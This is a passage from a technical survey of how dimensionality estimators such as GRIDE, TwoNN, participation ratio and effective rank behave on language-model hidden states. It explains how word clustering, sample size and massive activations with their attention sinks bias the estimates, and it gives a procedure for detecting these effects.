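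Di Noia and colleagues replace the visual choice with a statistical test that selects a neighbourhood for each point. They start from a TwoNN estimate of the dimension and enlarge the neighbourhood one point at a time until the density around the point differs significantly from the density around its next neighbour. They then estimate the dimension again by counting how many of the points in each neighbourhood also lie in a smaller ball with the same centre. If the smaller ball has τ times the radius, it should contain a fraction τ^d of the points, where d is the dimension. The new dimension changes the density calculation, so they repeat the procedure until the estimate stops changing.

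This method handles regions of different density better than one fixed k, but the researcher still chooses how strict the test is and how large a neighbourhood may become. In a depth profile, it also brings back the problem of measuring different layers at different scales. Plotting the selected neighbourhood sizes next to the estimated dimensions helps to spot this, since if both jump at the same layer, a change of scale may explain the jump in dimension.

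### How repeated final words change the estimate

None of these rules accounts for which texts are neighbours. Hidden states of the same final word in different contexts usually lie closer together than those of different words. A hidden state's neighbours may all share its final word or have many different final words, depending on k and on how often each word occurs. Osman and colleagues measured how much this matters for last-token samples.

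They collected about 84 million passages from WikiText-103, a set of English Wikipedia articles. Each passage contains three full sentences and part of a fourth, cut off after a randomly chosen word. From the passages that end in a noun, they built eleven samples of exactly 10,000 texts, with 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 distinct final nouns. Within a sample, every noun ends the same number of texts, but the preceding sentences vary. They ran GRIDE at six scales on every layer of Qwen3-8B and repeated the analysis on seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

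At each scale the curves formed two groups. Samples with few nouns had low dimensions in all layers, and within this group fewer nouns meant a higher dimension. Samples with many nouns had high dimensions, which increased with the number of nouns up to a ceiling. One curve lay between the groups, starting near the low group and joining the high one by the final layers.

A counting argument predicts which sample falls in between. Let N be the number of texts, n the number of distinct final nouns and m = N/n the number of texts per noun. Each text has m − 1 others with the same final noun. Suppose these are always its nearest neighbours. GRIDE compares the neighbours of rank k/2 and k, so there are three cases:

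- If k < m, both neighbours share the text's final noun. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime, in which the estimate measures how one word varies with context.
- If k/2 < m ≤ k, the nearer neighbour shares the noun and the farther one does not. The ratio compares a distance within one word's cluster with a distance to another cluster.
- If k/2 ≥ m, both neighbours end in other nouns. In this global regime, the estimate measures how different words are arranged relative to one another.

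The transition begins when m = k, and since m = N/n, this means

n = N/k

For N = 10,000 and k = 128, the transition begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 nouns. It ends at about 156 nouns, when m has fallen to 64 and the nearer neighbour also has to come from another noun. The 100-noun sample, with 100 texts per noun, lies in this range. At each scale, the same calculation places exactly one of the eleven samples in the transition.

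| k | Transition begins (nouns) | Transition ends (nouns) | Sample in the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,000 nouns, 10 texts each |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 nouns, 20 texts each |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 nouns, 40 texts each |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 nouns, 100 texts each |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 nouns, 200 texts each |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 nouns, 400 texts each |

If the argument is right, the transition should depend only on k/m. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against this ratio for four layers of Qwen3-8B, and the curves for all six scales overlapped, with more scatter in the last layer. The transition also appeared where predicted in the other seven models, with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and in samples that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives and other word classes. The formula has no adjustable parameters but assumes that hidden states cluster by final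 word, so these results also support that assumption.

The ceiling follows from the same count, since at least a fraction 1 − (m − 1)/k of the k neighbours must come from other nouns. At k = 512, this minimum is 99.4 per cent for 2,500 nouns and 99.8 per cent for 5,000, and the two curves are almost identical.

Osman and colleagues suggest that, in the local regime, fewer nouns give higher estimates because each cluster contains more contexts and so covers more directions. But the edge effect that generally lowers neighbour estimates could produce the same pattern. At k = 128, a neighbourhood covers about 1 per cent of a word's cluster when the sample has one noun, but almost two thirds when it has 50, so that it reaches the edge of the cluster from nearly every point. The order of the curves in this regime may therefore be weak evidence about language.

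### Same-word neighbours by layer

Osman and colleagues checked the clustering assumption directly. For each text, they computed the fraction of its m − 1 nearest neighbours that shared its final word. This fraction would be one if the clusters were perfectly separate. It was close to one in early and middle layers for all samples, then declined. For samples with many different nouns, it fell to between about 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers. Without clustering it would be about 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 nouns, so the clusters are still detectable even in the last layers.

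The decline means that a profile can move from one regime towards the other even if N, k and the texts stay the same. A neighbourhood smaller than m contains almost only one word in early layers but can contain several in late layers. The curves in the transition had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, and Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact of the change. The broader peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes.

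Their comparison of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B at k = 128 shows how a difference in vocabulary can make a comparison misleading. The noun sample had more than 2,600 different words, with fewer than four texts per word on average, and was in the global regime. The preposition sample had about 43 words, with roughly 230 texts per word on average, and was mostly in the local regime. Nouns had the higher dimension in almost every layer, but the noun estimates measured how many different words are arranged, while the preposition estimates measured how single words vary with context.

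When each sample had 25 words with 400 texts per word, both samples were in the local regime, and prepositions had the higher dimension. This means that a typical preposition varies in more directions across contexts than a typical noun of similar frequency. Comparing the set of prepositions with an equally large set of nouns would require both samples to be in the global regime, which for 43 equally frequent words and 10,000 texts means k must be at least 466.

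Ordinary text contains more examples of some words than of others. If one word ends 5 per cent of 10,000 texts, its 500 hidden states are in the local regime at k = 64, while the hidden states of a word that ends only ten texts are in the global regime. A published profile from natural text then averages over both regimes. A researcher can measure how much of the sample is in each regime by counting, for every text, how many others end in the same token.

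Osman and colleagues point out that texts may also cluster for other reasons, such as a specialised topic. The count applies to any such group, including the tokens of a single answer in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*.

### What to hold fixed

The number of hidden states N should be the same in all layers and models. If removing duplicates reduces N at layer 0, a random subset of the same size can be used at the other layers. Adding texts reduces random error but does little to correct the underestimation at high dimension. Samples that are too small also affect measures that do not use neighbour distances. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) reports that a naive estimate of dimensionality for Llama 3 is much too low when there are few sentences.

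If the number of texts, N, has to differ, it is better to keep N/k constant than k. With 100 final nouns and k = 128, a sample of 10,000 texts is in the transition. A sample of 50,000 has 500 texts per noun, so the same k gives a purely local estimate. Raising k to 640 keeps the larger sample at the same place in the transition, because the ratio of k to the number of texts per noun is unchanged. Papers should also define the k they report, since "k = 32" can refer to the nearer neighbour or the farther one.

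The conditions compared have to match in final-word diversity, both in the number of distinct words and in how often each occurs. When comparing models, it is safer to count tokens, because two models may split the same word differently, so that one ends a text with a whole word and the other with a common suffix. Comparing layers within one model keeps the final tokens the same, but the same-word fraction still has to be checked at each layer because the clusters can break up in deeper layers.

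In a last-token sample, text length changes how much context each hidden state can contain, but not the number of points, N. Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurements for Pythia and OPT on the Pile with 128 tokens instead of 20 and obtained very similar results. In a within-prompt sample, text length equals N. A neighbourhood of 64 tokens covers a sixteenth of a 1,024-token prompt and an eighth of a 512-token prompt, so k should be halved for the shorter prompt to cover the same fraction.

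Repeated partitions show how much a profile varies between draws of texts. Cheng and colleagues used five partitions of each corpus. Osman and colleagues used four per sample, and the variation was often too small to see in the plots. However, their four partitions contained the same nouns in different passages, so the spread does not include the effect of choosing other nouns. To measure that effect, one would draw a new set of final words for each partition while keeping their number and frequencies the same.

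## Measuring dimension from variance

Neighbour distances describe the local structure of a cloud of hidden states. Many researchers instead measure how the variance of the whole cloud is divided among directions. This is quick to compute and doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood scale, but a few distant points can determine the result.

### From a spectrum to a dimension

Subtracting the mean from N hidden states of one layer and running a principal component analysis gives the variance along each principal direction. These variances are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix, and the full list, ordered from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives the shares of total variance p₁, p₂, …, where p₁ is the PC1 share.

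The simplest summary is a component count, the smallest number of directions whose shares of the variance together reach a chosen threshold. The threshold varies between papers; *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives an example with 98 per cent, and Cheng and Antonello use 99 per cent.

The participation ratio (PR) needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

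If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is m. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes PR, but it raises the rank by one because rank counts all nonzero eigenvalues.

Matrix entropy applies the standard entropy formula to the same shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The effective rank is e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalue shares p₁, p₂, and so on. Like PR, it equals m for m equal eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* points out that ln PR is a special case of matrix-based entropy. The general formula, Rényi's entropy of order α, is ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + …)/(1 − α). It approaches H as α approaches one and equals ln PR at α = 2. A higher order gives large shares more weight, so PR never exceeds the effective rank.

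Some papers use "effective rank" for a different number. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) computes the entropy from the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, not from their squares. Since the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values, this is equivalent to taking the square root of every eigenvalue before computing the entropy, which makes the large ones less dominant.

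### Adding one large eigenvalue

A cloud with variance 1 in each of 100 directions has a PR and an effective rank of 100. Adding one direction with variance 900 brings the total variance to 1,000. In the last column of the table, that direction still has variance 900, but the other 100 units of variance are concentrated in only ten directions.

| Measure | 100 eigenvalues of 1 | One of 900 and 100 of 1 | One of 900 and 10 of 10 |
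|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Components for 90% | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Components for 99% | 99 | 91 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.234 | 1.233 |
| Matrix entropy H | 4.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Effective rank e^H | 100 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Effective rank, unsquared singular values | 100 | 59 | 6.5 |

The participation ratio (PR) falls from 100 to 1.23 although all 100 original directions are still there. It also hardly changes when the remaining variance is spread over ten directions instead of 100. This is because the sum of squared variance shares is at least p₁², where p₁ is the PC1 share, so PR cannot exceed 1/p₁². It also cannot be lower than 1/p₁. With a PC1 share of 0.9, PR lies between 1.11 and 1.23, whatever the other eigenvalues are. In layers where one direction dominates, a depth profile of PR therefore shows little more than the PC1 share.

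Entropy depends somewhat more on the small eigenvalues. In the middle column, the large share contributes only 0.09 to H, while the hundred small ones contribute 0.69. The effective rank is still only 2.2, even though there are a hundred further directions.

When the first principal component (PC1) holds 90 per cent of the variance, the 99 per cent count still reflects the other directions. They hold the remaining 10 per cent, and the count leaves out only a tenth of that, so it equals one plus the 90 per cent count computed on those directions alone. The 99 per cent count includes other directions only if PC1's share is below 0.99. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this share in the middle layer of ten models and found values from 0.70 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.999 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, both the 90 and 99 per cent counts would be one.

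A high percentage of explained variance can hide a large error. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few learned directions. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component.

### How one per cent of the points can dominate the variance

An eigenvalue of 900 does not require a cloud that is stretched out as a whole. Start again with variance 1 in 100 directions, pick a fraction f of the points at random and move them all by the same distance s in a new direction, at right angles to the others. The variance in that direction is

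f(1 − f)s²

For f = 0.01, this equals 900 when s is about 301 units. Two random points in the original cloud are about 14 units apart, so the moved points are more than 20 times that distance away.

Distances among the other 99 per cent of points do not change, nor do distances within the moved group, because its members move together. In a sample of 10,000 points, roughly 2 per cent of the unmoved points lose one of their two nearest neighbours to the move, and the next nearest point replaces it. The 100 moved points have only each other as near neighbours, at greater distances than before, but TwoNN uses ratios that do not depend on density. Its estimate hardly changes, while the participation ratio drops from 100 to 1.23.

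PCA and TwoNN give different dimensions here because most of the variance lies along the one direction that separates the two groups, while neighbours within each group still differ in a hundred directions.

GRIDE gives a similar result to TwoNN as long as the neighbourhood is smaller than the moved group. At k = 128, a moved point's 64th neighbour belongs to its own group but its 128th is about 300 units away. The ratio for that point is very large and lowers the estimate, as with the word clusters that Osman and colleagues studied. A single moved point, such as the first token of one prompt, is about equally far from all its neighbours, so its ratio is close to one. One such ratio among a thousand makes almost no difference to the estimate.

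In real models, massive activations displace a few hidden states in this way. Delisle and Tan found that the PC1 share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 to 3 per cent when they left out the first token of each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent, so leaving out the first token is not always enough.

Something similar happened in a study of protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. An erratum to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) explains that an earlier version had included the token marking the start or end of each sequence. These tokens had much longer vectors than the rest. Excluding them raised the effective dimension, but it still rose and then fell across the layers. In other cases, excluding such tokens could change the shape of the profile if the size of the displacement differs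 between layers.

### What centring changes

Subtracting the mean removes whatever all hidden states have in common. Suppose every point in the 100-dimensional cloud also has the value 30 in one extra coordinate. The variance of that coordinate is zero, so PR is 100 after centring. Without centring, PCA uses mean squares instead of variances, so the extra coordinate contributes 900 and PR falls to 1.23.

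*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes a few coordinates like this in the residual stream of language models, with huge, nearly constant values on every token. Each coordinate's value is a large mean plus a small variation. Setting the whole coordinate to zero destroys the model, but removing only the variation did no harm in that paper's experiments. An uncentred measure mostly reflects the mean, while a centred one leaves it out.

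Centring does not help much if only a few points are displaced. The moved 1 per cent give the new direction a mean square of 909 before centring and a variance of 900 afterwards. Computing the top share with and without centring is therefore useful. If the share falls sharply after centring, most hidden states share a large offset. If it stays high, the hidden states differ along that direction, though perhaps only because of a few of them.

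### Why curved clouds have higher linear counts

The rolled sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension two but varies in three directions. For a curve, the gap can be much larger. For example, an angle t that runs once around a circle can define a curve with 100 coordinates: √2 cos t, √2 sin t, √2 cos 2t, √2 sin 2t, and so on up to √2 sin 50t. Each coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are 1. Participation ratio and effective rank are therefore both 100, the same as for the 100-dimensional cloud. But the curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because t alone determines each point, and TwoNN would return about one for a dense random sample.

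Networks also curve their representations. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports a toy network whose hidden states spanned 40 linear directions but had an intrinsic dimension of only 7 or 8. In a single-layer control, the hidden states spanned 64 linear directions and had an intrinsic dimension of 62.

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020), a paper on brain recordings, concludes that a low linear count is evidence for low dimension, but a high count is not evidence against it. This holds if the count covers all the variance. If the count covers only 90 per cent, and a few displaced points supply that 90 per cent, a count of one is not evidence for low dimension.

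Running PCA on small neighbourhoods reduces the effect of curvature, because a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) picks a random point, finds its k nearest neighbours and computes the participation ratio of those k + 1 points. However, k + 1 points span at most k directions, so a high-dimensional cloud needs large neighbourhoods, which are more curved. Local PCA therefore requires choosing a scale, as GRIDE does.

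When the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate differ, knowing which is larger can help explain why. If the participation ratio is far smaller, a dominant direction is the likely cause. If it is far larger, the cloud may be curved, but TwoNN may also be too low because of near-duplicates or a high true dimension.

### Component counts in language models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted components in 16 models. Their English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives in sentences, and they took the hidden state at each word's last token. The table gives the number of components needed in the first, middle and final layers of eight of the models.

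| Model | Coordinates | 50% of variance (first / middle / final) | 90% of variance (first / middle / final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 37 / 1 / 1 | 402 / 1 / 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 / 1 / 118 | 838 / 1 / 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1 / 96 | 1,952 / 1 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 1 / 9 | 835 / 1 / 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 8 / 11 | 1,129 / 794 / 611 |
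| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 310 / 41 | 1,772 / 2,279 / 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 240 / 35 | 1,722 / 2,051 / 1,119 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 123 / 100 / 88 | 461 / 451 / 446 |

In the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models, one component accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layer. Li and Subramani link this to very large activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest absolute value was about 8,000 and occurred in the middle layers. In Llama, it was 30 to 40 and occurred in the final layers.

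A layer with a count of one can still hold other information. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, Li and Subramani could still predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 97 per cent accuracy from a linear function of the hidden state. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two directions held 90 per cent of the variance after GPT-2's third block, but that keeping only the high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. Li and Subramani call their counts an upper bound on the effective dimension, which is misleading in these layers.

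The high counts for Llama also depend on which tokens are sampled. Li and Subramani needed 240 components to explain half the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Delisle and Tan found 97 per cent along a single component in the same model's middle layer. For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani needed eight components to reach half the variance, and Delisle and Tan found 78 per cent along the first alone. Delisle and Tan included every token position, and they trace Llama's dominant direction to the BOS token. Li and Subramani sampled nouns, verbs and adjectives, which excludes BOS tokens and would explain the difference. The contrast between Llama and GPT-2 in the table may therefore reflect where each model has its large activations more than whether it has them.

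Even without a dominant direction, the choice of variance threshold can change the shape of the profile. From the first layer of Llama to the middle one, the number of directions needed to explain 50 per cent of the variance falls from 373 to 240, but the number needed for 90 per cent rises from 1,722 to 2,051. OLMo-2-7B shows the same pattern. In the middle layer, the leading directions hold a larger share of the variance, while the remainder spreads over more directions. The same hidden states can show either a steady decline or a mid-layer peak, depending on the threshold, so a paper should report more than one.

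### Fewer hidden states than coordinates

After centring, N points span at most N − 1 directions. A within-prompt sample of 1,024 tokens can therefore yield at most 1,023 components, so it could not produce the count of 2,051 for Llama. Component counts from samples of different sizes are comparable only if both samples are much larger than the number of coordinates.

The participation ratio is also too low in small samples, because it counts pairs in which a hidden state is matched with itself. Ignoring centring, PR is the average of |x_i|²|x_j|² over all pairs of hidden states, divided by the average of (x_i · x_j)². In the cloud with 100 eigenvalues of 1, the squared dot product averages 100 for two different points but about 10,000 for a point with itself. With 100 points, self-pairs make up 1 per cent of all pairs and double the denominator, so PR is about 50 instead of 100.

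*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a general rule for this error. If the sample includes all coordinates of the hidden states, as it normally does for a language model, the rule reduces to

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/N + 1/PR_true

If the true value is 100, a sample of 1,000 points gives an estimate of about 91, and a sample of 10,000 gives 99. The paper's correction averages only over pairs of different points, with similar adjustments for centring.

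The same paper tested the correction on the last tokens of 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected profile was too low but still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. This is consistent with the rule, which predicts that with 48 sentences, a true rise in dimension from 50 to 200 would appear as a smaller rise, from about 24 to 39. The corrected profile also showed finer differences between layers that were not visible in the uncorrected one.

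The rule assumes that all hidden states have about the same length, so it does not apply when a few are displaced by hundreds of units. The participation ratio then depends on whether the sample includes one of them. If 1 per cent of texts produce a displaced hidden state, 37 per cent of samples of 100 texts contain none, and their participation ratio is about 50. A single displaced state lowers it to about 1.2.

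Averaging hidden states can cause the opposite error. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token by its mean hidden state over several contexts. The random error in these means adds a little variance in every direction, which raises PR. The effect can be large because there are so many directions. If ten eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0, adding 0.01 in each of 4,096 directions raises PR from 10 to about 245. To remove this error, the paper splits the contexts in half and computes PR from the covariance between the two sets of means. Independent errors in the two sets cancel on average.

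## Detecting massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In one middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

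The massive values occur at the same few coordinates for every input. In LLaMA2-7B these are coordinates 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. Which tokens have them depends on the model. In GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B, only the starting token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break has them too. In Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also appear at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Coordinates that are large for most tokens are a separate problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was also a massive-activation coordinate.

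### How massive activations form and disappear

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how massive activations rise, plateau and fall with depth. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward sublayer of layer 2 writes the massive values into the residual stream. The layers that follow typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates, so the massive values persist. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, then cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Some models spread these steps over several layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, layers 4 and 5 both write massive values.

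The PC1 share rises and falls with the massive activations. Delisle and Tan measured it after every layer of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. It was 5 per cent for the embeddings, then 10, 21, 59 and 93 per cent after layers one to four respectively. It stayed above 87 per cent up to the ninth layer, dropped to 45 per cent after the eleventh, and was 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed between about 4 and 5 per cent. Steep rises and falls in such a curve show where the model writes and cancels a few large values, and the other tokens may have changed very little there.

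A feed-forward sublayer can produce such large numbers in one step because it multiplies two functions of its input. In Llama and Qwen models, it computes

output = W_down · [SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)]

where x is the token's normalised hidden state, the three W are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If it left all numbers unchanged, every output coordinate would be a sum of products of two input coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that for the massive coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, a single direction s dominates this sum, so that

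output at coordinate k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²

Doubling the overlap between x and s therefore quadruples the output. The massive coordinates have large factors λ_k and share almost the same direction s, which is why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The starting token overlaps strongly with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

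### Which assumptions hold across models

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. They compared the vector before and after SiLU at the first token, in the layer that writes the massive values. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be close to one. These values were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA2-7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption roughly holds in only one of their six models. That count depends on the threshold for "roughly", since an 8B DeepSeek model reached 0.92 and 0.77, but the assumption clearly fails in the two Qwen models.

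Mao and colleagues attribute massive activations to one coordinate of the sublayer's normalised input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. For the first token of one test sequence, its value was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. As this value, c, grows, the sublayer's output approaches c² times a fixed vector that has the pattern of massive activations. To test this, they fed the sublayer random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

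Under both explanations, the output grows with the square of the input, and the two may be compatible. SiLU can suppress most entries of the vector, as it seems to do in the Qwen models, while leaving unchanged the few that write the massive values. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that normalisation contributes to the rise. In Qwen3-4B, the learned scaling factors before the decisive feed-forward sublayer enlarge the first token far more than the others.

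Massive activations can form without any of these details. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models with the feed-forward sublayers replaced by single linear layers or by more attention, and activations of 600 to 700 still appeared. In these models, the values built up gradually over several layers. A detection method should therefore search all layers instead of assuming one sudden jump early in the network.

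### How normalisation produces an attention sink

The next sublayer receives a normalised copy of the hidden state. Without its learned scaling, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B. The four massive values quoted above probably belong to two tokens, 2,622 and 1,547 to one and 802 and 477 to the other, because the two pairs have almost the same ratio (1.69 and 1.68).

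| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Massive values before normalisation | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| Length of the vector | about 3,044 | about 933 |
| Massive values after normalisation | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| A typical value of 0.2 after normalisation | 0.004 | 0.014 |

After normalisation the two tokens are almost identical, although one vector was three times as long as the other. Their differences in the remaining 4,094 coordinates are now close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to one between such tokens.

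Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and gives more weight to keys that match the query. Keys are linear functions of normalised hidden states, so tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key in every text. An attention head can learn queries that match this key, and these tokens then receive most of the head's attention regardless of their content. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrate on these tokens from the third layer on, directly after the massive values appear.

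Mao and colleagues weakened the attention sink in LLaMA-3.2-1B by lowering only the input value at coordinate 894 of the first token. With this value at its normal 8.8, the token received 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. At −7.5 and below, it received about 46 per cent. The massive activations had disappeared by −25.

An attention sink is not a reliable sign of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of one 7B model and counted the heads in which some early token received, on average, more than 30 per cent of the attention.

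| Variant | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation before each sublayer | 3,818 | 46% |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 520 | 45% |
| Extra normalisation, with the input normalised only for queries and keys | 92 | 42% |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61% |
| Standard normalisation, training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13% |

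All five models predicted text about equally well. In the third variant, attention maps would show strong sinks, but the hidden states contain no massive activations by the usual definition. The last variant has a value ten times the standard one but few sinks. Judging a depth profile requires examining the hidden states themselves.

### A detection procedure

The search for massive activations should use the same texts, special tokens and measuring point as the profile. They show up in a plot of the largest and median absolute values at each layer, taken over all tokens and coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 texts of 4,096 tokens and plotted the three largest values. Typically, the maximum rises to thousands of times the median, stays level, and falls near the last layer. The ratio to the median is more useful than the fixed limit of 100 because hidden states differ in scale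 between models.

The next step is to list the position, token and coordinate of each very large value in a middle layer. If the same few coordinates recur at a few tokens, the values are massive activations. If a coordinate is large at most tokens, it is an outlier dimension, and leaving out tokens will not remove it. Plotting the length of each hidden state is a useful cross-check. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a token's position along PC1 and the length of its hidden state, even without the first tokens.

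The next step is to compute the PC1 share in every layer for four sets of tokens: all tokens, all except those in the first position, all except special tokens such as BOS, and all except those on the list. A large fall in the share shows that the omitted tokens caused the dominance. When the share is close to 100 per cent, the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance, p₁/(1 − p₁), makes changes easier to see. In Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out the first position lowered the share only from 99.87 to 99.68 per cent, but the ratio fell from about 770 to about 310. The first tokens had supplied more than half of the dominant variance, but PC1 still dominated without them.

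Text length also affects the share. If each text contains a fixed number of tokens with massive activations, making the texts four times as long cuts the proportion of these tokens, and so the ratio, to a quarter. Delisle and Tan's measurements for a middle layer of Pythia-160M fit this well. They found a PC1 share of 88 per cent for texts of 128 tokens, which predicts 64 per cent for 512 tokens and 31 per cent for 2,049. They measured 67 and 33 per cent. Two papers can therefore report very different PC1 shares for the same layer only because they cut their texts at different lengths.

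### Leaving out the first token

Delisle and Tan ran these exclusion tests on the middle layers of six models, using texts of up to 128 tokens. For the two models that normally add a BOS token, they also ran the tests without it. The table gives the PC1 share in per cent.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
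| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Leaving out the first token removes the dominant direction in GPT-2 and in Llama with its BOS token. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, a dominant direction remains because other tokens also have large activations. A researcher who tested this method on GPT-2 and then applied it to Qwen would still be measuring mostly one direction.

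Without the BOS token, Gemma has no dominant direction, but Llama still does. Llama's massive values are confined to BOS when it is present, but removing the first position no longer helps when it is absent, so later tokens must then have massive values as well. The same model can therefore need different corrections depending on whether the tokeniser adds BOS, a setting that papers often do not mention.

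In Gemma's row, removing the first position lowered the share only to 66.7 per cent, while removing special tokens lowered it to 14.9 per cent. For texts of up to 512 tokens, removing the first position changed nothing. Padding is probably the reason. Delisle and Tan removed the first position of the array, which contains padding instead of BOS if the software pads short texts on the left. Finding BOS by its token ID is safer than relying on its position in the array.

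Samples that seem to exclude the first token can still contain it. GPT-2 does not add a BOS token by default, so if a sentence begins with a noun, that noun is the starting token and has the massive values. This would explain why Li and Subramani, who sampled only nouns, verbs and adjectives, needed just one component for half the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. Last-token samples can also contain massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop of a text has them, so in a sample of single sentences, the final token of each would too. If some texts end in a full stop and others in a word, PC1 would mainly separate these two groups.

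### Changing the measurement or changing the model

Leaving a token out of the analysis does not change any hidden states, because the model has already computed them with that token present. Deleting a massive activation during the forward pass changes the input to every later layer.

To show how large the effect can be, Sun, Chen and colleagues took the layer where massive activations first appear and set them either to zero or to their average over 100 texts. They then measured accuracy on five question sets and perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

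| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive values set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive values set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive values set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

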